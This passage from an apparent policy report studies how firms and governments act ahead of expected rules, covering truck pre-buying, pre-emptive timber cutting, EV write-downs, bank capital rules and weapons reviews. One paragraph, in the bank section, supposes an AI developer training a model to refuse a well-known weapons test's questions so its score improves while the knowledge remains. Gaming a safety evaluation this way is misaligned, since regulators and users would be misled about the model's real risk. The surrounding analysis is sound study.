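Environmental groups have challenged the idea that pre-buying seriously harms truck makers. The consultancy ERM (2022) found no sign that it affected manufacturing employment around the 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014 standards. But factories can keep their workforce steady while sales rise and fall, so this finding does not rule out a shift in sales. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic* points out that truck sales tend to peak before recessions, so a slump after a new standard may have another cause. This is a reasonable caution about the 2007 standard, since a recession was close.

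Buyers rushed to order trucks again in 2026, ahead of a standard due in 2027. *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out* (Fisher, 2026) reports that they had filled the year's remaining production slots by early September. An operator who wanted an engine built to the old standard could no longer be sure of getting one, however much it would save.

By then the rule was changing. The EPA had proposed to cut the required emissions warranty from ten years or 450,000 miles to five years or 100,000 miles, and to delay a longer durability requirement from 2027 to 2030, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Proposes to Weaken Emissions Standards for Heavy Duty Vehicles*. FleetOwner's *The Great EPA27 Engine Pivot* (2026) described manufacturers and operators revising their plans in October. Heavy Duty Trucking's *EPA 2027 Uncertainty Slows Truck Orders*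 (2026) reported that in November, operators with rising income were holding back orders because they did not know what 2027 trucks would cost or when the trucks would be available.

The same rule had therefore caused a rush while its cost looked predictable and a pause once it did not. The pause fits the option-value argument that firms wait when important news is near, but it was short. *Class 8 truck orders soar after October swoon* (De Lombaerde, 2026) reports that orders rose sharply in November because of strong freight rates and pent-up demand, although the EPA's rule was still unclear.

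### Cutting timber before woodpeckers arrive

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to harm a protected animal, and regulators and courts have read "harm" to include damage to its habitat. The restriction applies only where the animal lives, so a landowner can legally cut down a forest that would suit a protected bird if none live there yet.

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests mainly in pines more than 70 years old. Under federal guidelines from 1985, a private owner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. Estimates of the timber income lost on 200 acres ran from $30,000 to $200,000. An owner could avoid that risk by never letting the trees grow old. A 1996 guide from the National Association of Home Builders called this the "scorched earth" technique.

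Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether owners in North Carolina did this. They used a forest survey of the same 1,199 plots in 1984 and 1990, and found that owners had harvested 385 of them. They counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, reasoning that more birds nearby meant a greater chance of restrictions. Their statistical model also accounted for the trees' age, species and value, the quality of the land, and whether a timber company owned it.

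Owners with more woodpeckers nearby were more likely to cut their trees. A 50-year-old stand had an estimated 44.1% chance of being harvested over the period if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171, the typical number in the region with the most birds. Counting colonies within 10 miles gave a similar result. Counting those within 5 miles also showed more cutting near colonies, but the effect was not statistically significant, perhaps because restrictions already prevented some of those owners from cutting.

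Owners with the most colonies nearby also harvested their trees about three years earlier on average than those with few. Lueck and Michael think this difference probably reflects a few owners harvesting much earlier, rather than everyone harvesting slightly earlier. Ben Cone, for example, lowered the age at which he harvested his pines from 80 years to 40. If one owner in ten switched from harvesting at 70 years to harvesting at 40, the average would fall by three years.

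Many owners gave up little or no timber income by cutting before their trees suited woodpeckers, because pine grown purely for timber is ready to cut at 30 to 35 years. Early cutting mainly harmed the birds and people who valued old forest. Lueck and Michael estimate that it removed between about 5,000 and 15,000 acres of suitable pine, enough in ideal conditions for 25 to 76 colonies. Private land in the birds' main North Carolina stronghold held only 84 colonies in the early 1980s.

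The Act also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from cutting, and Lueck and Michael could not measure how much forest that saved, so these figures do not show that the Act harmed the species overall. They estimated early cutting by comparing areas with many birds to areas with few, which may differ in ways the survey did not record. But they still found early cutting when they measured the distance to the nearest colony instead of counting colonies.

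Changes in policy may have weakened the incentive to cut early. In 1992 federal officials drafted guidance that roughly halved the area an owner had to protect, and in 1995 they introduced Safe Harbor agreements. According to News From The States, an owner who signs one must maintain the number of woodpeckers already on the land. If more arrive, the owner may remove the trees those birds use after giving 60 days' notice, so that officials can try to move the birds. Lueck and Michael (2004) found early cutting in data from the 1980s but little evidence of it in the 1990s. The timing fits the policy changes but does not prove that they caused the difference.

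A specific threat of regulation could still prompt landowners to act quickly. In 2006 the US Fish and Wildlife Service told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, that it was mapping woodpecker habitat. Owners responded by felling mature pines, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006). When North Carolina proposed tighter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months, according to a newspaper report cited by Lueck and Michael.

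### Electric cars and the rules that weakened

In 1990 California ordered the largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold in the state emission-free by 1998, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In 1996 the state dropped the targets for the years before 2003. It later let carmakers meet much of the remaining requirement with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. A company that had built factories to meet the 1990 targets would have had far more capacity than the rule ended up requiring. The regulators had correctly signalled that California would push for cleaner cars, but they later changed both the timing and the strictness of the requirements.

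Carmakers invested much more in electric vehicles three decades later. General Motors said in 2020 that it would spend $27 billion on electric and autonomous vehicles over five years, and it aimed to make the vast majority of its vehicles electric by 2035. Carmakers then took about $55 billion in charges in the year to February 2026 as they scaled back such plans, according to the Reuters report *Global Carmakers Book $55 Billion Hit From EV Rollback* (Parodi, 2026).

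| Company | Charge | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Stellantis | $26.5 billion | Revised its range to suit customer demand and new US emission rules |
| Ford | $19.5 billion | Cancelled several electric models and turned to petrol and hybrid ones |
| General Motors | $6 billion | Unwound electric-vehicle investments and settled with suppliers |
| Volkswagen | $6 billion | Delayed some electric Porsches in favour of hybrid and combustion models |

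These charges add up to $58 billion, or about $55 billion counting only the $3.5 billion impairment within Volkswagen's figure. Such charges can exceed the cash a company pays out. About $4.2 billion of General Motors' $6 billion was for supplier settlements, cancellation fees and similar costs, and the rest was mainly a reduction in the recorded value of its assets. Stellantis expected to pay out about €6.5 billion of its €22.2 billion over four years.

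Carmakers' losses on electric cars had several causes, and only some of them involved rules. Strict limits on a carmaker's average emissions make each electric sale more valuable, because it helps the company keep selling petrol vehicles. When the United States eased its standards, electric cars lost some of that value, so part of the loss came from misjudging how strict the rules would be.

US tax credits for electric cars ended in September 2025. They had been worth $7,500 to the buyer of a new car and up to $4,000 to the buyer of a used one. A company that counted on these credits had forecast a subsidy rather than a regulation. Chapman (2026), in *GM hit with $6 billion in charges as EV incentives cut*, links General Motors' charge to both the lost credits and the eased standards.

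Demand and competition also mattered. Parodi describes price wars in China, strong new Chinese rivals and weaker electrification targets in Europe. Stellantis chief executive Antonio Filosa attributed the company's charge to "over-estimating the pace of the energy transition", which depends on customers as well as governments. Electric cars still sold well for some companies. China's BYD produced 2.26 million of them in a year and overtook Tesla as the largest maker.

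Nobody can divide the $55 billion among these causes from the reported figures, and the causes depend on one another. The relaxed standards were expensive partly because demand was weak. If American drivers had wanted more electric cars, the companies could have kept selling them after the rules weakened. But if the rules had stayed strict while demand fell, the companies would still have needed the electric models and might have sold them at a loss.

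The size of the charges also does not show that the original decision was unreasonable. Carmakers took a risk by preparing for strict rules, but they would have faced large costs if they had not prepared and the rules had arrived as planned. The accounts include the money lost on the investment, but not the losses it might have prevented under a different government.

### What firms said they expected

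An outsider can only guess from a carmaker's investments what rules it expected. *Climate Regulation and Emissions Abatement* (Ramadorai and Zeni, 2023) used more direct evidence from questionnaires that North American public companies answered between 2011 and 2017 for the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit organisation. The companies stated how much and how soon they expected climate regulation to affect them, what emission cuts they planned, and what they emitted.

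Before governments agreed the Paris climate treaty in December 2015, the average company was lowering its expectations of regulation while its emissions grew. From 2016 to 2017, companies cut emissions sharply. Those that had published plans for future cuts made the largest reductions, even though their beliefs about regulation had changed less than other companies'.

Ramadorai and Zeni tried to explain this with a model of a firm that expects a carbon tax of unknown size at a future date. The firm can cut its emissions by reducing its polluting equipment, but rapid changes cost more than slow ones. The model matched the average behaviour of companies with published plans only when the expected tax was about $80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Permits in the EU's carbon market cost about $10 at the time. The $80 is an estimate of the tax that firms implicitly expected, whereas some utilities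 openly wrote shadow prices for future carbon limits into their plans.

But this simple model predicted gradual cuts, and the real ones were sudden. The fit improved when Ramadorai and Zeni added a second firm and assumed that polluting becomes less profitable when a competitor cleans up, because the polluter's reputation suffers. One firm then leads and the other follows, and both have more reason to act than the expected tax alone would give them. They estimated that this reputational effect was worth about 15% of the cost of the expected tax.

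They then tested the model on later events. After President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris treaty, companies expected less regulation and postponed their planned cuts. With its settings unchanged, the model predicted the pattern of emission cuts that followed. This is better evidence than a fit to past data, but the companies volunteered their answers, and those willing to discuss climate policy may respond to it more than others.

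Firms may also respond to a proposal that never takes effect. In 2014 the EPA proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would have limited carbon dioxide from power plants, but lawsuits and a change of government kept it from coming into force. Lily Hsueh's *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action*, in The Regulatory Review, compared US and foreign companies among the world's 500 largest from 2011 to 2015. The two groups disclosed similar amounts about their emissions until 2013, but US companies improved faster once the EPA announced its proposal. Among companies that disclosed, the plan was associated with scores almost 14 points higher out of 100 at those with a manager responsible for climate policy than at those without one.

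Disclosure costs much less than rebuilding a power station, and companies that already had such a manager could do it most easily. Disclosure is also still useful to investors if the rule never takes effect. Hsueh's result is therefore evidence that companies will take inexpensive steps to prepare for an uncertain rule, but weaker evidence that they will make large investments.

### Why some firms complied early and others rushed

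DuPont expected to profit from selling what the new rule would require, whereas a truck operator in 2007 paid for equipment that mostly benefited other people, through cleaner air. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins used this difference to predict that later greenhouse gas standards for trucks would give operators no reason to buy older models early. Those standards would raise prices too, but the EPA expected operators to recover the extra cost within several years by using less fuel.

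What firms did also depended on whether they could avoid the rule by acting early. The limits on CFCs applied to each year's production, so DuPont could not have exempted itself by building another factory in 1986. But a truck bought before a new standard took effect stayed under the old one for its whole working life, and a landowner who cut mature pines avoided restrictions for decades, until new trees grew old enough for woodpeckers. Buying trucks and cutting pines early were both legal and cost little compared with complying.

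Firms that tried to comply early still got into trouble when their investments suited only one possible future. The carmakers' plans depended on strict emission rules, generous subsidies and willing buyers lasting for years, and their supplier contracts were expensive to cancel. DuPont's HCFCs reduced ozone damage but could not meet the demand to eliminate it. Its HFCs stayed in use longer, although their effect on the climate was already known when the car industry adopted them. The electronics manufacturers did better by removing the need for the chemical, which protected them against rules that nobody had yet proposed.

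An AI developer could be in either position. If customers will pay for a safeguard once every competitor has to offer it, the developer has the same reason DuPont had to build it early and support the rule. If the safeguard mainly protects other people and the rule exempts models already on sale, the developer has a reason, like the truck operator's, to launch before the rule takes effect.

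## What did banks do when capital and trading rules were expected?

Regulators can check directly whether a truck has the cleaner engine, but banks calculate many of the figures that their regulators check. A bank that expects a stricter rule can therefore change either its business or how it values and classifies the business it already has.

Many bank rules concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. A capital requirement sets the minimum capital a bank must have as a percentage of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

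Suppose a bank has $7 billion of capital and $100 billion of business loans, which count in full when regulators calculate its capital ratio, so the ratio is 7%. If regulators demand 9%, the bank can raise another $2 billion from shareholders (9 ÷ 100 = 9%). Or it can shrink its loans to $77.8 billion and put the money into government bonds, which don't count in the calculation (7 ÷ 77.8 = 9%). Either way the bank could survive a worse wave of defaults, but the second option leaves its customers with $22 billion less credit. The bank might also find a more generous way to calculate its capital, which would raise the ratio without making the bank safer.

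### Mortgage servicing and Basel III

The Basel Committee is a group of bank supervisors who agree on international standards, which each country then writes into its own law. In December 2009, after the financial crisis, it published a first draft of the standards known as Basel III. One provision concerned mortgage servicing rights. A bank that makes a mortgage and sells it to an investor often keeps collecting the payments for a fee, and records the right to those future fees as an asset.

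The draft would have made banks deduct the whole value of these rights from their Tier 1 capital, the kind that absorbs losses best. A later version let them count rights worth up to 10% of Tier 1 capital but gave those rights a risk weight of 250% instead of 100%. The mortgage industry's trade association estimated that this would make the rights 63% more expensive to hold, even for a bank below the 10% cap.

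Hendricks, Shakespeare and colleagues (2016), in *Responding to Regulatory Uncertainty*, used the cap to test whether banks wait for a final rule before they act. They collected quarterly accounts from 166 US bank holding companies for 2007 to 2014. At the end of 2009, sixteen of these had servicing rights worth more than 10% of their capital. The sixteen included JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, along with some small banks in states such as Kansas and Wisconsin. The other 150 served as the comparison group. The question was how much more the sixteen changed than the 150 did, and when:

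- **During 2010**, the Basel Committee was still settling the text.
- **From January 2011 to June 2013**, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was deciding on the American version.
- **From July 2013 to December 2014**, banks had the final US rule and were waiting for it to bind.

The sixteen affected banks lobbied against the treatment of servicing rights. Hendricks and colleagues reviewed more than 2,800 comment letters and found that these banks were about 32 percentage points more likely than other banks to send one opposing that treatment, though they were no more likely to send a comment letter overall.

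The sixteen banks were also complying with the provision they opposed. In 2010 they were already making fewer mortgages for resale than the other banks, servicing fewer loans and putting lower values on their servicing rights. All three gaps grew in the later periods. The banks seem to have made part of the change while the provision's wording could still change, and to have left the rest until they knew what it said.

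*Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation* (Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues, 2023) found that banks lobbied and changed their reporting before they changed their business models, whereas the paper's 2016 draft had described lobbying and compliance as simultaneous. Banks began with the steps that were easiest to undo. A bank can raise a valuation again next year, but once it sells a servicing portfolio, it also loses the monthly contact with borrowers that helps it sell them other products.

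Banks have considerable freedom in these valuations. Servicing rights rarely trade, so each bank estimates their value with its own model, and earlier research found estimates ranging from nothing to 3.8% of the unpaid loan balance. For example, a bank with $10 billion of Tier 1 capital might service $100 billion of mortgages and value the rights at 1.2% of the loans, which is $1.2 billion, or 12% of its capital. If the bank lowers its estimate to 0.9%, it records a loss of $300 million (ignoring tax), and the rights fall to about 9.3% of its remaining capital. This brings the bank under the cap without changing which mortgages it services.

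Hendricks and colleagues regard the lower valuations as strategic, but some may have been honest. If a bank's borrowers had become more likely to default, collecting from them would have cost more, and the rights would have been worth less.

The timing makes it fairly likely that the proposal caused the changes. The two groups of banks had shown similar trends before December 2009, and the proposal came more than a year after the worst of the crisis. But several of the sixteen were among the country's biggest mortgage lenders, so the comparison cannot separate the proposal's effect from that of anything else that happened to big mortgage lenders in 2010. Regulatory scrutiny is another possible cause. Nationstar, which took over servicing from banks, told investors in 2012 that banks were under pressure from "increased regulatory scrutiny" as well as capital requirements.

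Hendricks and colleagues also compared listed banks with private ones and large banks with small ones. They concluded that banks acted sooner when they had more to gain from showing investors an early commitment, or were more certain that the rule would apply to them. In 2010 investors still worried about which banks were sound, so a bank could benefit from showing that it already met the stricter standard.

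Not every bank prepared for new capital rules. *How Do Banks Respond to Capital Regulation?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, examined how US banks reacted when Basel III changed the way they measure capital. Banks with $10 billion to $50 billion of assets adjusted their capital ratios, but banks with less than $10 billion did not respond either before or after the new rules came out. The smaller banks may have had capital to spare.

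Another part of Basel III made some banks count paper gains and losses on bonds and other securities they might sell before maturity as part of their capital. Chircop and Novotny-Farkas (2016) found that bank shares fell on news that made this change more likely. Affected banks then cut their holdings of the riskier securities in this category, relative to unaffected banks.

### The Volcker Rule

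In July 2010 Congress passed the Volcker Rule to make banks take less risk. The rule restricts banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds and private equity. Regulators still had to work out the details, and Chung, Korte and colleagues (2015) thought banks would probably not have to comply fully before 2017.

Several banks announced that they were complying early. Keppo and Korte set out in *Full compliance?* to check whether they were and what effect it had, and reported the results in *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*. Affected banks had reduced their trading books, relative to total assets, by 2.34% more than other banks. But their overall risk had not fallen, because the returns on their assets had become riskier. There was also some evidence that they took more risk in their remaining trading and hedged their ordinary banking business less, for example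 against changes in interest rates.

Keppo and Korte's explanation is that a bank has a level of risk it wants to run, so if a rule closes off one source, the bank finds another. A bank that closes a trading desk and stops insuring its loans against a rise in interest rates looks more compliant but may be no safer.

Falato, Iercosan and Zikes give a more favourable account of the Volcker Rule in *Banks as Regulated Traders* (2021). They used confidential data to see how each week's trading profits moved with the markets. US banks' trading was heavily exposed to the stock market before the rule, and the banks cut that exposure afterwards. This is better evidence about trading itself than Keppo and Korte's, and it is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that trading became riskier. It doesn't contradict their main finding, since a bank can take less risk on shares and more on its loans.

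Neither result shows how much the Volcker Rule alone was responsible. The affected banks were the ones with large trading businesses, and regulators also raised capital requirements for trading after the crisis. The banks' own announcements suggest that the rule was at least part of the reason their trading books shrank. The finding about overall risk is more open to doubt, because many other things affect how risky a large bank is.

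### The European capital exercise of 2011

Banks had years to prepare for Basel III and the Volcker Rule. In 2011 the European Banking Authority gave a group of large European banks only months to reach a core capital ratio of 9%. That case shows most clearly how banks reach a higher ratio when they can choose the method, although it involved little anticipation.

It is also the best of these cases for identifying a cause. The authority selected banks mainly by their size within their own country, so a bank in a small country could be selected while a similar bank in a larger country was not. *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2019) matched selected banks with similar unselected ones and compared how they changed. Early adjustment would have made the comparison less clear, but the demand came so suddenly that the selected banks had little chance to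 adjust beforehand.

The selected banks raised their core capital ratios by 1.9 percentage points more than the others, according to IWH's *Higher capital requirements*, a summary from the German institute where Gropp works. They did this mainly by shrinking, cutting their credit volumes by 16 percentage points without raising their level of capital. At companies that depended on these banks for larger loans, assets and sales each grew by five percentage points less, and investment by six.

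Gropp and colleagues think debt overhang explains the choice. When a bank is weak, much of the benefit of new capital goes to its lenders, whose loans to it become safer, while the shareholders pay for it, so shareholders would rather the bank made fewer loans. Gropp and colleagues propose that regulators require an amount of capital instead of a ratio. Under that rule, the bank in the earlier example could not reach $9 billion of capital by cutting its loans to $77.8 billion.

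Banks with more time might behave differently. The exercise took place during the euro crisis, when selling new shares was expensive, and the deadline was too short for a bank to build up much capital from its profits. A bank that expects a higher requirement in five years can retain part of its profits each year and keep lending. The European results are therefore strong evidence of how weak banks respond to a sudden demand for capital, but a poorer guide to how healthy banks respond to a requirement they expect years ahead.

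### Better figures without safer banks

Some of the European banks' improvement was only on paper. To calculate a bank's regulatory capital, regulators start with the capital in its accounts and make adjustments, such as deducting assets that might be worthless in a crisis. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues found in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* that the selected banks substantially increased their regulatory capital by reducing these adjustments, without a matching increase in the capital in their accounts.

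Investors do not seem to have thought the banks safer. *Do Capital Requirements Make Banks Safer?* compares official measures of solvency after the 2011 exercise with measures that regulators do not use. The official measures improved, but the others got worse because the market value of the banks' shares fell and did not recover. The decline fits a loss of profits better than a fear that governments would no longer rescue large banks. A bank that meets its capital ratio by giving up profitable lending may have less money to cover later losses.

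Risk can also leave the banks altogether. Nationstar and similar firms, which are not subject to bank capital rules, grew by taking on mortgage servicing that banks no longer wanted. BRG's *Mortgage's Second Act* (2026) reports that the share of new government-backed mortgages made by lenders other than banks rose from 30% in 2013 to more than 82% in early 2026. BRG, a consultancy that advises banks, blames this largely on Basel III's treatment of servicing rights. That probably overstates the effect of one provision, but an effect in that direction fits what Hendricks and colleagues found. The provision may have worked if its purpose was to protect banks from losses on servicing rights, but showing that it made mortgage lending as a whole safer would require evidence that the new lenders could survive a bad year.

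So a regulator who sees firms complying early still needs to check how they are doing it. The same applies to AI. A developer that expects a law against models that help people make weapons could remove the dangerous knowledge from its model, or it could train the model to refuse the questions in a well-known test. Either would improve the model's score on that test, but the second model might still answer if someone rephrased the questions.

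### The Basel III endgame

The last parts of Basel III, which American bankers call the "endgame", still had no final US rule in early December 2026. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve's board voted 4–2 to propose a version that it estimated would have raised affected banks' capital requirements by 16%. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the work. Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller voted against the proposal.

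Banks lobbied hard against the proposal, according to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报, 2026). In November 2023, with more than two months left for comments, the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, said that the final rule would have "broad support" on the board (RegReport, *Stricter capital rules proposal issued by a split Fed board*, 2023). The proposal had just passed 4–2 and would need to change to get that support, so banks had reason to expect a different text. By Bernanke's test, they also had good reason to put off anything they could not reverse, since important news was coming and much of it might show that early work had been a mistake.

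The estimates then fell. A revised plan in 2024 would have raised capital requirements by 9% for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). By 2026 Bowman held Barr's old post, and regulators started over. The Federal Reserve's *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (2026), a staff memo of 19 March, set out three replacements. One covers the largest international banks and those with large trading businesses, another changes the standard calculation for other banks, and the third changes the extra capital required of the most important banks. At that day's meeting, the chair presented them as ways to match requirements more closely to risk (Federal Reserve transcript, 2026).

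Together, the Basel and G-SIB proposals would lower capital requirements. Fed officials put the reduction at $20 billion to $21 billion across the banking system, excluding separate changes to stress tests and limits on borrowing, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. The board approved the proposals 6–1, with Barr dissenting and calling the reductions "unnecessary and unwise".

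A bank with a capital requirement of $100 billion that planned for each version of the rules would have expected a requirement of $116 billion in 2023, then $109 billion, and then slightly less than $100 billion. These figures are rough because the estimates cover slightly different sets of banks. The bank would have been right that the United States would finish Basel III, but wrong about how strict the rules would be and even about whether they would raise or lower its requirement.

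On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly. The board has scheduled its vote for 10 December, according to an investment newsletter, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026). The new framework for the largest banks would then take effect over five years. The package is softer overall, but it includes a stricter rule for large regional banks, which would have to start counting paper gains and losses on their securities in 2027, much as the banks that Chircop and Novotny-Farkas studied had to.

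It is hard to establish how far the first proposal led banks to build up capital after 2023. The proposal covered nearly all the largest US banks, so there is no comparable group of unaffected banks. They were also dealing with higher interest rates and the aftermath of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse that year, either of which could make a cautious bank hold more capital.

If some banks did prepare for the 16% increase, they can undo most of that preparation. A bank with more capital than it needs can lend more, pay dividends or buy back its own shares, and Gayed recommends JPMorgan's shares partly because JPMorgan could do this. The preparation would still have had a cost, since the bank went without those loans or payouts for several years. But a carmaker that built an electric-vehicle factory for a rule that never came could not return the money to its shareholders so easily.

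Banks that began to retreat from mortgage servicing in 2010 correctly expected stricter treatment, but part of it may now be repealed. Dohnert (2026) reported in *Revamped Basel Proposal Not Attractive Enough for Banks* that the March 2026 proposals would abolish the deduction for servicing rights above a cap but keep the 250% risk weight. A bank that only lowered its valuations can revise them, but one that sold its portfolio would have to buy or build a new one and compete with the firms that replaced it.

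## What did governments and arms makers do when weapons limits were expected?

Arms makers sell mainly to governments, which also negotiate the treaties that limit weapons. A government that expects a ban can cancel an order, hurry a test, or argue for wording that exempts weapons it already owns. Before buying a weapon, some defence ministries also ask their lawyers how the law may change, because weapons often stay in service for decades. This legal review is the closest precedent for testing an AI system against a rule that does not yet exist.

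### Reviewing weapons against future law

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war, requires member states to review each new weapon and decide whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. This duty begins while engineers are still studying the idea. States must consider only the weapon's normal or expected use, since soldiers could misuse almost any weapon.

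Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006) wrote *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. Under the guide, reviewers start with rules on particular weapons, such as the bans on poison and chemical weapons. If none applies, they turn to general rules, including the bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and on weapons that soldiers cannot aim at a military target. Where treaties and custom provide no answer, reviewers should consider "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". They therefore consider moral standards as part of existing law, not as a forecast of future law.

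According to the guide, reviewers must apply the law that already binds their state. They need not consider future law, but according to the guide some states let them do so, to avoid the expense of buying a weapon that a new rule will soon restrict. Under the British military manual of 2004, reviewers try to allow for "likely future developments in the law of armed conflict". Under Norway's 2003 directive, they are to consider rules that may soon enter into force for Norway, and to give particular weight to legal views Norway has put forward internationally.

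The Norwegian test is narrower than the British one. It would cover a treaty that Norway was about to ratify, but probably not an early proposal. The British wording could cover a rule that officials only predict, and it leaves reviewers to decide how likely a change must be to count. Norway also considers its own diplomacy, which makes forecasting easier because a government that has campaigned for a ban will probably join it.

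McClelland (2003), who reviewed land equipment for the British armed forces, explains in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* how a reviewer might apply the British approach. The five criteria are treaty obligations, unnecessary suffering, the ability to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, environmental damage, and "future legal issues". McClelland argues that it would be "folly" to ignore trends in the law, because decades can pass between a weapon's first concept and its disposal. The B-52 bomber, for example, first flew in 1952 and was still flying missions over Afghanistan when McClelland wrote.

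In McClelland's forecasting method, reviewers study how the law has changed before and take part in current treaty negotiations, which gives them a sense of how it may change next. They can also look at the principles behind existing rules and ask what legal challenges a new weapon might provoke, so that engineers can change its design. Such a forecast does not need a draft treaty. But the article gives no probabilities and does not explain how to weigh a weapon's military value against the chance that states will later ban it.

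The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) shows when lawyers can influence a purchase. They review a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular model, and when the finished weapon enters service. They receive the results of trials and computer modelling, and ask the procurement team to check their understanding of the technology. Two lawyers sign the advice. Any change to a system's use or capability leads to another review.

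Raising a legal problem early can prevent the ministry from wasting a lot of money, but the 2016 document does not mention future law. It does allow lawyers to consult academic work and reports by the UN and campaign groups, where they might find signs of a coming rule.

William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, took a stricter view of what belongs in a review. In a 2016 talk printed in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's collection *Weapons and international rule of law* (2022), he argued that non-binding texts such as expert manuals cannot supply the criteria for a review. They can only repeat criteria found in binding law, or show governments where they need new law. A reviewer can follow both Boothby and McClelland by giving a verdict under current law and offering the forecast as separate advice.

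It is hard to know how much good the forecasts have done. Boothby complained that too few states review weapons at all, and thought that those that do must keep their reviews confidential for security reasons. McClelland agreed about confidentiality, because a proper review reveals what a weapon can and cannot do. Outsiders therefore cannot count the weapons that a ministry rejected or redesigned because a lawyer expected a ban.

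Older weapons may also escape review. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision, reports that more than 1,800 weapons and systems in the UK inventory entered service before the review duty applied to Britain. They are grandfathered only from the review, since any later ban that Britain joined would still cover them. Lawand and colleagues would have a state review its existing weapons when it joins a new treaty that may affect them. McClelland recommends monitoring the law throughout a weapon's service life, which can exceed 20 years.

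### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s engineers could make a laser that a soldier could carry and use to damage people's eyes from a distance. In 1988 US Army lawyers concluded that using lasers against enemy soldiers would be lawful, reasoning that the injuries were no worse than those from other lawful weapons. But Sweden was already pressing for a ban, and the ICRC held expert meetings on blinding lasers from 1989 to 1991. In October 1995 states adopted a protocol against them. The Army's lawyers may have been right about the law in 1988, but a reviewer who also followed the diplomacy could have warned that the law might change.

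The Army was meanwhile developing the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser for finding and disabling enemy sights. Human Rights Watch objected that it could also blind people looking through those sights. In September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the United States would not use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon cancelled the system the following month.

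The protocol might not have required the cancellation. It bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of their combat functions, but it permits blindness as a side effect of using lasers against optical equipment. The Army had always described its system as a weapon against sights. The timing suggests that the coming ban contributed to the cancellation, though the programme also had powerful critics, which may have made it easier to cut.

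Not every manufacturer held back. In 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was advertising the ZM-87, a portable laser that could injure people's eyes, and it reportedly continued production until about 2000. US forces later adopted "dazzlers", lasers that temporarily overwhelm a person's sight. The protocol can permit dazzlers because its ban depends on what a laser was designed to do.

Governments could give up blinding lasers easily because no army depended on them yet. The ban is therefore an encouraging precedent for rules on new technology, but a poor guide to how governments treat weapons they already hold in large numbers.

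### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some submunitions don't explode on landing and kill civilians later, sometimes years after a war. In May 2008 states meeting in Dublin adopted a convention that bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring cluster munitions. Many armies had large stocks, so they had more reason than with lasers to look for a rule that would let them keep some.

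Britain tried to keep the cluster munitions it considered more reliable. In March 2007 it withdrew two older types but kept others, including an artillery shell whose M85 submunitions were supposed to destroy themselves if they failed to explode on landing. Supporters of the shell quoted a failure rate of about 1%. Norwegian investigators then examined places in southern Lebanon where Israel had fired M85s in 2006, and estimated that about 10% had failed. During the Dublin talks the British government agreed to give up its remaining cluster munitions too.

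A treaty based on test results might have allowed the M85, but evidence from war made such a treaty harder to defend. Article 36 cites the history of British cluster munitions when it questions the spirit in which officials carry out weapon reviews.

The convention instead excludes weapons by their design. To be excluded, a weapon must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to detect and attack a single target, and have electronic mechanisms that destroy and deactivate it if it fails. Two anti-tank artillery shells, Germany's SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, qualify because each releases only two submunitions, which use sensors to find vehicles.

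Both shells were in development years before the Dublin talks, and their designers wanted to hit tanks with fewer rounds, so the makers don't deserve credit for predicting the treaty. Germany had also argued that the rules should exempt sensor-fuzed weapons. The shells fit the rule at least as much because governments protected weapons they already had as because manufacturers anticipated the law.

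The American company Textron used similar technology in its Sensor Fuzed Weapon, but this bomb released 40 small warheads, far more than the convention allows. Textron instead promoted it as meeting a standard the Pentagon had set in 2008, under which US forces would, after 2018, use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded.

The United States never joined the convention, but it still affected Textron. Members could not buy the bomb, and some investors refused to hold shares in companies that made cluster munitions. In May 2016 the US government held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia after reports that Saudi forces had used the weapon in Yemen. That August, Textron announced it would end production, citing falling orders and the difficulty of getting export approvals.

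In November 2017 the Pentagon dropped the 2018 deadline and let its forces keep less reliable munitions. Textron had relied on a standard that its own government abandoned, and foreign governments adopted one that its bomb could not meet. Textron's experience also shows that a rule can affect a manufacturer it does not bind, through customers and investors who follow it.

### Nuclear tests before a test ban

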